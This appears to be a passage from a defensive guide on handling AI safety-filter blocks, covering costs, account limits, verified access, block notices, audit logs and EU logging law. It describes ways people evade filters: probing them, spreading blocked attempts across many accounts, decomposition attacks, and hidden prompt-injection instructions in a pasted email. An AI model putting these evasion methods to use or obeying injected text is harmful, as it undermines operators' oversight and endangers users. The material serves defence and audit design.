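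Even with an accurate filter, some honest developers could pay much more than 1.5 cents. The price depends on the prompt's length, so one block on a 200,000-token collection of documents would cost $1, while a prober can keep prompts short. An application that sends 10,000 requests a day with a forbidden "reasoning" field in its template would cost its developer $50 a day until someone noticed. Anthropic may not count these blocks as false positives, because the template does request the model's reasoning.

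The bill also goes to whoever owns the developer account. Someone who probes the manufacturer's assistant through its chat page or with a stolen account key pays nothing.

Retrying on another model can add a further cost. Providers charge for storing the processed beginning of a long conversation, which makes later requests cheaper. A second model has to store the same text again, so the developer pays twice. AWS's *Fallback credit for refused requests (beta)* describes how Anthropic's refusals can include a one-time token that cancels this double charge. In the June 2026 version, the developer had to use the token within five minutes and resend the conversation unchanged. The credit covers only the storage, so in the three paid categories the developer still pays for the refusal.

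Email providers considered slowing senders down long before AI services did. In 1992 Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed that a sender's computer solve a puzzle for each message, which would barely affect an ordinary sender but would delay a spammer. In *“Proof-of-Work” proves not to work* (2004), Laurie and Clayton tested the idea against data from a large internet provider and also considered that spammers could solve the puzzles on hijacked computers. Gardner-Stephen summarises their result in *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, saying that a uniform puzzle hard enough to affect spam would also affect legitimate senders, and proposes giving the puzzles only to suspected spammers.

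*Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022) applies a similar idea to people who try to copy a model. The difficulty of each puzzle depends on an estimate of how much information the account has already extracted, so heavy extraction gets steadily slower while ordinary users barely notice. An AI service could similarly make the first ten blocks each day free and charge for the rest. Anthropic's rule depends on the category instead, and the company has published no figures on whether the charge reduces probing.

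### Limits on accounts

OpenAI responds to repeated flags in stages. Its *Safety checks*, which covers GPT-5 and mainly concerns biology and chemistry, describes extra checks like those in Codex as a mild first step for individual users. For an organisation that repeatedly reaches high risk thresholds, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, the organisation loses access to the model.

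When OpenAI withdraws access to its cybersecurity models because of suspicious activity, the restriction appears to last seven days. A customer who thinks the restriction is a mistake can ask support to lift it sooner.

One person's behaviour can therefore cut off a whole company. Developers can prevent this by sending a *safety identifier*, a stable code for the individual user, with each request. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends creating the code by hashing the person's username or email address, so that it doesn't directly show who they are. If an employee at the manufacturer kept probing the assistant, OpenAI could then restrict that employee after a human review and warnings, and the purchasing department could keep working. The identifiers are optional, so a company has this protection only if the developer has added them.

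An honest user whose identifier is blocked by mistake may have no obvious way to regain access. When OpenAI is highly confident of a violation, it blocks the identifier from its models completely, and it says it currently can't unblock one. It also expects developers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts.

In June 2026, OpenAI also described temporarily checking every request from an account that had recently sent many risky ones. By July, OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* no longer mentioned account-level checks, so it is unclear whether they continue.

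### How well blocks separate probers from honest users

An honest user who sends 200 prompts a day to a filter with a 1% false positive rate can expect two blocks. A prober who sends 1,000 prompts, of which the filter blocks 90%, gets 900. Almost any threshold between two and 900 blocks would separate the prober from the honest user.

Suppose the operator restricts an account after ten blocks in a day. If false positives are random, this honest user has about a 1 in 25,000 chance of reaching the threshold on a given day, while the prober reaches it after about 11 prompts. But a service with a million such users would restrict about 40 honest people a day, so the restriction needs a clear notice and a quick appeal.

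Daily limits on flagged prompts work better against probing than against misuse spread over weeks or months. In May 2025, Anthropic wrote that it expected people seeking help with weapons of mass destruction to need dozens of queries over weeks or months. Ten flagged prompts spread over ten weeks would never trigger a daily limit, so an operator also needs to count flagged prompts over a longer period for the most dangerous subjects.

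The separation breaks down when an account doesn't correspond to one ordinary person:

- **Shared accounts.** If 5,000 people use one application and each sends 20 prompts a day, a 1% false positive rate produces 1,000 blocks, more than the prober in the example. Safety identifiers solve this for users who log in. For visitors who don't, OpenAI suggests a session ID, which a prober can presumably replace by starting a new session.
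- **Professionals.** A security researcher who sends 200 prompts a day and has 20% of them blocked would collect 40 blocks and lose access by lunchtime.
- **Many accounts.** A prober who stays at nine blocks a day on each account needs only 100 accounts to make 900 blocked attempts.

The operator could measure the share of prompts blocked instead of the number, which would help the shared application. But a prober could hide 900 blocked prompts among 90,000 and have the same 1% block rate as everyone else.

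Large networks of accounts already exist. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude for training their own models. That averages fewer than 700 per account. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, mixed the traffic with unrelated customers' requests and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them. The companies weren't necessarily probing Claude's filters, but a prober could use the same kind of network. If an account's tenth block in a day triggered a limit, 20,000 accounts could each receive nine blocks a day, or 180,000 in total, without triggering it.

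### Watching several accounts together

An operator can look for similar suspicious prompts across accounts. AISI recommends this kind of monitoring against its own attack, because a filter that checks one prompt at a time can't detect a search that spans many prompts.

In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested a system for detecting cyberattacks split between accounts. An ordinary monitor first scores how suspicious each request is. The system then groups the request with similar ones from other users, and if a group collects enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model reviews them together. The system caught the attacks about 30% earlier than a standard monitor and added almost no delay for about 99% of traffic.

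Brown and colleagues also had testers try to defeat the system for two months. The system also caught ordinary attempts to get around the safeguards, because the testers reused variants of the same prompt on different accounts. Probers do much the same, so this is the most encouraging published result for slowing them down. But the traffic was simulated, with 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. The advantage shrank as the harmless share grew, and a real service would have far more harmless conversations for each harmful one.

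Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, found a limit to such defences. When attackers split a harmful task into individually acceptable requests and send them from accounts the service can't connect, every policy they tested either failed to stop attackers who could retry or blocked too many honest users. Probing is easier to detect because many of the prompts are suspicious by themselves. Sun and colleagues conclude that a defence also needs something such as reliable links between accounts, or a way to make new accounts harder or more expensive to open. A credit card or identity check at sign-up provides some of both, but requires honest users to hand over more personal information.

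### Verified access for professionals

If the operator verifies security researchers and biologists separately and relaxes their filters, it can keep strict limits for everyone else.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as updated in October 2026, has three levels. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware, and Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days. Red Team Access covers authorised attacks on an organisation's systems and is limited to 75 approved users per organisation. Anthropic aims to decide on these applications within two weeks but is currently missing that target because of high demand. Specialized Access covers critical systems such as power grids and is limited to 25 approved users per organisation. Anthropic reviews each application for this level with the US government.

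Individuals can apply only for Defense Access, which requires a paid plan, a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Anthropic normally requires approved users to let it keep their data so it can look for misuse. It also warns that some of their permitted work may still be blocked.

OpenAI's equivalent is Daybreak. According to OpenAI, individuals can apply for the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, if they verify their identity and own a physical security key. Daybreak Red, which covers authorised attacks and penetration testing, is for organisations. Approval for Blue doesn't reduce refusals on the newest models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, and neither tier covers products that a company offers to its own customers.

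Verification can also go wrong. OpenAI apologised after a technical error in its checks led it to remove access from some Daybreak Blue users, who had to apply again with no guarantee of approval. Its support staff can't override a failed verification or give details of the checks behind it. An honest researcher may therefore get a clear notice that a prompt was blocked but no useful explanation of why they failed verification.

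Biologists have fewer options. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards "can create high friction" for some beneficial research, but the program is open only to selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a biologist with a personal subscription says they are limited in half of their work and asks why individuals can't apply.

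These programmes also attract impostors. Anthropic says that people most often set up fraudulent accounts through education accounts, security research programmes and start-up schemes, and that it has since tightened verification for all three. Neither company has published how many false positives its programme prevents or how many impostors get in.

### Deciding what to reveal, when and to whom

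The best-supported change to the notice itself is to replace scores with broad categories, since Tramèr and colleagues found that models were much harder to copy when they did not return scores.

OpenAI's *Retrieve a safety alert* gives an example of broad categories. The alert classifies an AI agent's suspicious activity as a possible unintended data transfer, unintended data access, destructive activity or "other". It also includes a request ID and a one-sentence reason. OpenAI derives the reason from the category, so it makes the alert easier to read without giving a prober more information.

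Delaying the notice would slow down a prober who needs each result before choosing the next prompt. With a delay of 30 seconds, 660,000 attempts made one after another would take about 229 days. An honest user who is blocked twice a day would wait one extra minute a day. But if the prober could run the attempts in parallel from 1,000 accounts, the search would take less than six hours.

The operator would also have to delay successful answers, or senders could infer the block from the wait. OpenAI's extra checks come close to this, since they delay answers to a suspected user whether or not the answers pass. OpenAI suggests that developers show a loading symbol, so the user at least knows that the service is still working. A longer delay would do more harm. If the purchasing employee learned about the blocked Hartley email the next morning, the mistaken letter of complaint would already have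 gone out.

The operator can also give different people different amounts of detail. The employee needs to know that the filter blocked the email and how to continue, while the company's administrator may need the exact rule. An anonymous visitor to a public chatbot could get the same basic notice as the employee, with a reference number but no rule. Honest users lose some time because they have to ask the administrator for any further detail.

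Only someone with access to the developer's project can retrieve OpenAI's alerts. This restriction doesn't stop a prober who opens a developer account, so the operator would do better to give sensitive details only to organisations it has verified.

Privacy settings can reduce what even a legitimate administrator receives. If a customer's agreement limits what OpenAI stores, the reason in the alert is blank. The alert still includes the broad category and the request ID, which the customer can use to ask OpenAI about the request.

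## What should the audit log hold that the reply leaves out?

A short block notice works only if the audit log holds the full details for support staff and investigators, and a reference number links the notice to its log entry.

Arcjet, a security company whose filter runs inside the customer's own application, tells developers in *AI prompt injection detection* to keep replies generic and not explain exactly what the filter flagged. But when the filter blocks a prompt, Arcjet's sample code writes "Request blocked due to prompt injection" to the application's log without a user or request ID, so support staff couldn't match a complaint to that line.

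For an internal assistant like the manufacturer's, a short random reference number would do if the system checks that it isn't already in use. The sample ID in CrowdStrike's *User experience* has 32 characters after its prefix, which is too long to read out easily over the phone, so the banner lets users copy it. A five-digit number is much easier to handle, but if the system picks from 100,000 numbers at random without checking, there is an even chance of a duplicate after about 370 blocks. Numbering the blocks in order avoids duplicates but lets a prober work out how many other blocks happened between two of their own.

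### A sample record

The table shows a record of the block on Hartley's email at turn three of the earlier conversation. The last column, read from top to bottom, is the full notice the employee sees.

| Field | Entry in the log | What it is for | Notice to the employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 December 2026, 10:42:17 UTC | Putting events in order | – |
| Sender | Employee 7F3A, through the purchasing assistant | Finding the person and the application | – |
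| Affected part | Turn 3, pasted email | Repairing the conversation | – |
| Action | Withheld the whole message | Telling blocks from flags and failed checks | "We didn't pass Hartley's email to the assistant |
| Rule | Indirect prompt injection | Correcting the right rule after a mistake | because it contains hidden instructions. |
| Score | 0.88, with a threshold of 0.50 | Finding doubtful blocks | – |
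| Filter version | Injection filter 4.2 | Explaining why results change | – |
| Model that answered | None | Spotting fallbacks | – |
| Notice shown | Template 7, English | Knowing what the employee has read | Rewording your message won't help, but you can type in the facts you need. |
| Reference | 48213 | Joining the notice to the record | If you think this is a mistake, contact the IT help desk and quote reference 48213." |
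| Blocked text | Link to a restricted store, deleted after 30 days | Examining the hidden instructions | – |

Much of this would belong in any security log. Under NIST's catalogue of controls, an audit record should establish what happened, when and where it happened, its source and outcome, and who was involved. OWASP's guide to logging recommends much the same. The log for an AI filter should also include the score, the affected part of the prompt sequence, the notice and the model that answered.

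The filter version in the log may not show which model made the decision. AWS periodically updates the models behind its filters without any action by the customer, so a guardrail can start blocking different prompts while its version number stays the same. If false positives suddenly double and nobody at the company has changed a setting, the times in the log may be the only clue. Sending the blocked prompt through the filter again also won't necessarily reproduce the original decision.

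Scores are more useful if the operator also keeps them for prompts that the filter allowed. The scores of blocked prompts show how many would have passed under a looser threshold, but the operator needs the scores of allowed prompts to find out how many more a stricter threshold would block.

The record should also have room for a reviewer's finding. When an employee pastes an email into a message, the filter may not detect that somebody else wrote it. Once a reviewer has added that the text came from Hartley, the block shouldn't count towards any limit on the employee's account.

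### What the main products record

Amazon Bedrock's invocation log is off until the customer turns it on. According to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*, the log then records the time, a request ID, the model, the request, the response, and the account or role that called the model. If hundreds of employees use one application, the log may name only the application unless the developer adds a code for each employee in an optional tag field. AWS lists no separate field for the filter's rule or score.

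The log also records only calls made through one of AWS's endpoints, the addresses to which applications send requests. It doesn't record calls made through another, `bedrock-mantle`. A developer who moved an application there could lose logging without noticing, since the application would keep working.

According to Google Cloud's *Correlate Model Armor logs with Gemini Enterprise logs*, each prompt to Gemini Enterprise, Google's workplace assistant, produces three log entries. The first has Model Armor's detailed findings but not the user's identity, the second has the identity and a session token, and the third has only the overall verdict. To find out whose prompt triggered the filter, an investigator has to take the token from a label in the first entry, convert a few characters that the two logs encode differently, and search for the matching token in the second. Google Cloud provides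 a script for this. Matching is easier when an agent calls an outside tool and the customer has switched on tracing, because Model Armor's entry then includes a trace ID.

Developers who call Model Armor directly can avoid the search by creating their own ID. The examples in Google Cloud's *Configure logging* attach an ID to both the prompt check and the answer check. If the application puts the same ID in the block notice, support staff can find both checks with one search.

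Microsoft's Copilot audit records include whether the assistant opened each document and, if a policy blocked access, the policy's name and rules. They don't contain the full conversation. TechInformed's *Microsoft playbook makes AI incident response a telemetry problem* reports that Microsoft directs investigators to separate tools for the text of prompts and responses. Copilot's logs come with the Microsoft 365 subscription, but Microsoft provides logs for other companies' AI apps only if the customer turns on pay-as-you-go billing. An employee who pasted the Hartley email into one of those apps might leave no record in Microsoft's log.

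### Blocks that monitoring misses

A complete log doesn't help much if alerts are based on the wrong field. An alert that counts only errors would miss Claude's refusals, which Anthropic reports as successes, even in batches. AWS counts its filter's interventions separately from client and server errors. AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock Guardrails using CloudWatch metrics* shows that customers can also divide this count by guardrail version, rule type, and whether the filter was checking a prompt or an answer. This would make it easy to see a jump in blocks after a new version.

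For Claude, Anthropic recommends recording one event for each refusal and another for each response from a fallback model, and setting an alert on the gap between the two counts. If there are 100 refusals and 40 fallback answers, 60 requests got no answer.

Later turns in the same conversation can make this count misleading. After a fallback, Anthropic often sends these turns straight to the second model, and each one counts as another fallback response even though nothing was refused. If the 40 conversations continued for 60 more turns in total, both counts would be 100 and the gap would disappear, with 60 requests still unanswered. Developers can avoid this by counting these turns separately. They can identify them because the response lists every model that tried to answer, and these turns have no entry for the original model. Developers should also check the stop reason, because the last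 model in the chain may have refused too.

The log should also keep the reason for the first refusal when a fallback model answers. Anthropic now includes the refusal category in the marker that shows the switch. In late November 2026, *Fallbacks*, part of the guide to UK AISI's testing tool Inspect, still described the category as unavailable in this situation, which is probably out of date. The guide also describes declined attempts as unbilled in one passage and as sometimes billed in another. A developer can check by looking at a real response.

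Later turns that go straight to the fallback model have no category, so the log also needs a conversation ID to link them to the original refusal.

A missing category can also distort cost estimates. Without the category, Inspect can't determine whether Anthropic charged for a refusal that came before any output, so it leaves all such refusals out of its estimate when a fallback answers. If Anthropic billed 1,000 of these refusals, each with 20,000 tokens at $5 per million, the estimate would be $100 too low, and a spending limit based on it would take effect too late.

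UK AISI warns that, by default, if a classifier blocks a task in Inspect and the agent stops, the task typically scores zero, as if the model had tried and failed. Researchers can have Inspect report an error instead, but unless they change another setting, the first error ends the whole evaluation.

The audit log should have a separate entry for prompts that the filter never checked. In Arcjet's sample code, a failed check produces a different status code and log line from a block. Without such an entry, an investigator who found no flag on a prompt would assume that the filter had approved it, even though the filter might have been down.

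### Trying out a filter without blocking

Before a filter starts blocking, the operator can run it in a trial mode that only records what it detects, like Uber's shadow mode. Arcjet recommends its version, `DRY_RUN`, for measuring false positives on real traffic. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* gives an example in which a customer sets a content filter to its highest strength, which blocks text even when the filter's confidence is low. In the trial, the filter detects violence with low confidence and takes no action. The customer can then reduce the strength before any user gets a block notice. AWS returns these findings in the trace, which the application has to store.

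Suppose a two-week trial covers 50,000 prompts and the filter flags 500. Staff review 200 of the flagged prompts, chosen at random, and find that 180 were legitimate. About 90% of the flags are therefore false positives, or roughly 450 prompts (0.9% of the traffic). With 200 reviews, the margin of error is about four percentage points, so the true number is probably between 430 and 470.

This review can't show how many attacks the filter missed. If 1 prompt in 1,000 is an attack and the filter catches 95% of them, only about 1 in 20,000 of the allowed prompts is a missed attack. Staff could read allowed prompts for weeks without finding one, so testing the filter on known attacks makes more sense.

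A trial can also exaggerate how many blocks users will see. In trial mode, Hartley's email would stay in the conversation, and the application would resend it with every later turn. If the conversation lasted another nine turns, the log could show ten flags where a live filter might have blocked one message. Counting affected conversations as well as prompts would correct for this. Real attacks also get through during a trial, so a trial is safest when another filter is already working.

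The audit log should record the action taken as well as the rule that matched, because a detection doesn't always lead to a block. CrowdStrike, for example, always runs its browser tool's rules for AI answers in "Report Only Mode", which logs detections without blocking anything. An administrator who sees such a detection shouldn't assume that the tool protected the user.

### The dangers of keeping the text

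A log of blocked prompts collects some of the most sensitive and hostile text that passes through a service. AWS's *Create your guardrail* warns that blocked content appears as plain text in the invocation log. If the filter stops an employee from sending a customer's card number to the model, the number still goes into the log, where other staff may be able to read it. AWS says customers can turn the log off, but they would then lose the rest of the record.

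Keeping the blocked text in a separate store, with fewer readers and an earlier deletion date, avoids most of this problem. OWASP's logging guide also advises against recording passwords, access tokens and payment card details. The main log can hold a hash of the blocked text, which is a short code calculated from it. Investigators could then see that the same hidden instructions had appeared in several files without reading them. However, changing even one character changes the hash, so altered copies won't match. Hashing also doesn't protect short values such as phone numbers well, because anyone who knows the method can try every possible number.

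Someone also has to decide when to delete the logged text. Once a customer turns on invocation logging in Bedrock, AWS stores the logs until the customer deletes the logging configuration.

Hostile text can remain dangerous after the filter has blocked it. Microsoft, for example, sends its records of AI interactions to security analysts' tools. If an analyst asks an AI assistant to summarise the day's blocks and one record quotes Hartley's email, the hidden instructions reach a second model, which may have access to far more than supplier prices. An operator can reduce the risk by giving AI tools only the structured fields, such as the rule and the time, and leaving the quoted text for people to read. If a tool does need the text, the operator should filter it again and limit what the tool can do.

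Zero-retention contracts cause the opposite problem, because the provider may have no text to look up. They may still allow some records. OpenAI can restrict a zero-retention customer after suspicious activity passes a threshold, so it must keep some measure of that activity. But if the purchasing employee appealed a block, the manufacturer's own log might hold the only copy of the prompt.

The contract limits what OpenAI stores, but the customer can still keep a log. OpenAI advises developers to keep audit logs when their agents can take sensitive cybersecurity actions. A company that has promised its own users not to store their prompts can still record the time, rule, score and action. Support staff could then confirm that a block occurred, but they would have to ask the user for the prompt to judge whether the block was a mistake.

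### Legal duties to keep records

The EU's AI Act requires logs only for systems it classifies as high-risk, and those duties don't apply yet. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* lists the starting dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety rules, such as medical devices. According to the National Law Review, the stand-alone systems include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

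Stand-alone systems originally had to comply by August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the timetable that July, citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national oversight.

| Article | Who or what it covers | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The high-risk system itself | It must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
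| 19 | Providers, which develop the system | Keep the automatic logs that they control |
| 26 | Deployers, which use the system in their work | Keep the automatic logs that they control for at least six months |

The six-month minimum applies unless other EU or national law provides otherwise, and the European Commission's *Article 26* mentions data protection law in particular. A company that deletes blocked text after 30 days would therefore need to check whether the text is part of the system's automatic log.

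Article 12 requires logs of events that help to identify risks and monitor the system, but leaves most of the details open. It specifies what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must include when each use started and ended and who verified the result.

The manufacturer's purchasing assistant probably isn't high-risk, since the listed uses include hiring but not comparing supplier prices. Suppose the company used AI to rank job applicants, and a filter withheld one applicant's CV because it contained hidden instructions. The block could determine who gets an interview, so the log should almost certainly include it, even though Article 12 doesn't mention filters.

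A 2026 paper, *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, argues for a broader reading of the law because logs of inputs, outputs, model versions and errors aren't enough where people and AI work together. It attributes many failures to confusion over who is responsible or to poor human oversight. In the hiring example, a log that met this standard would also show whether the recruiter saw the block notice and what the recruiter did next. That goes beyond the wording of Article 12, but it would help an investigator find out why the company overlooked an applicant.

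The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that the policies cover a particular AI system, or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs. A company can test retrieval by giving its help desk a reference number from five months ago and seeing whether anyone can find the record.
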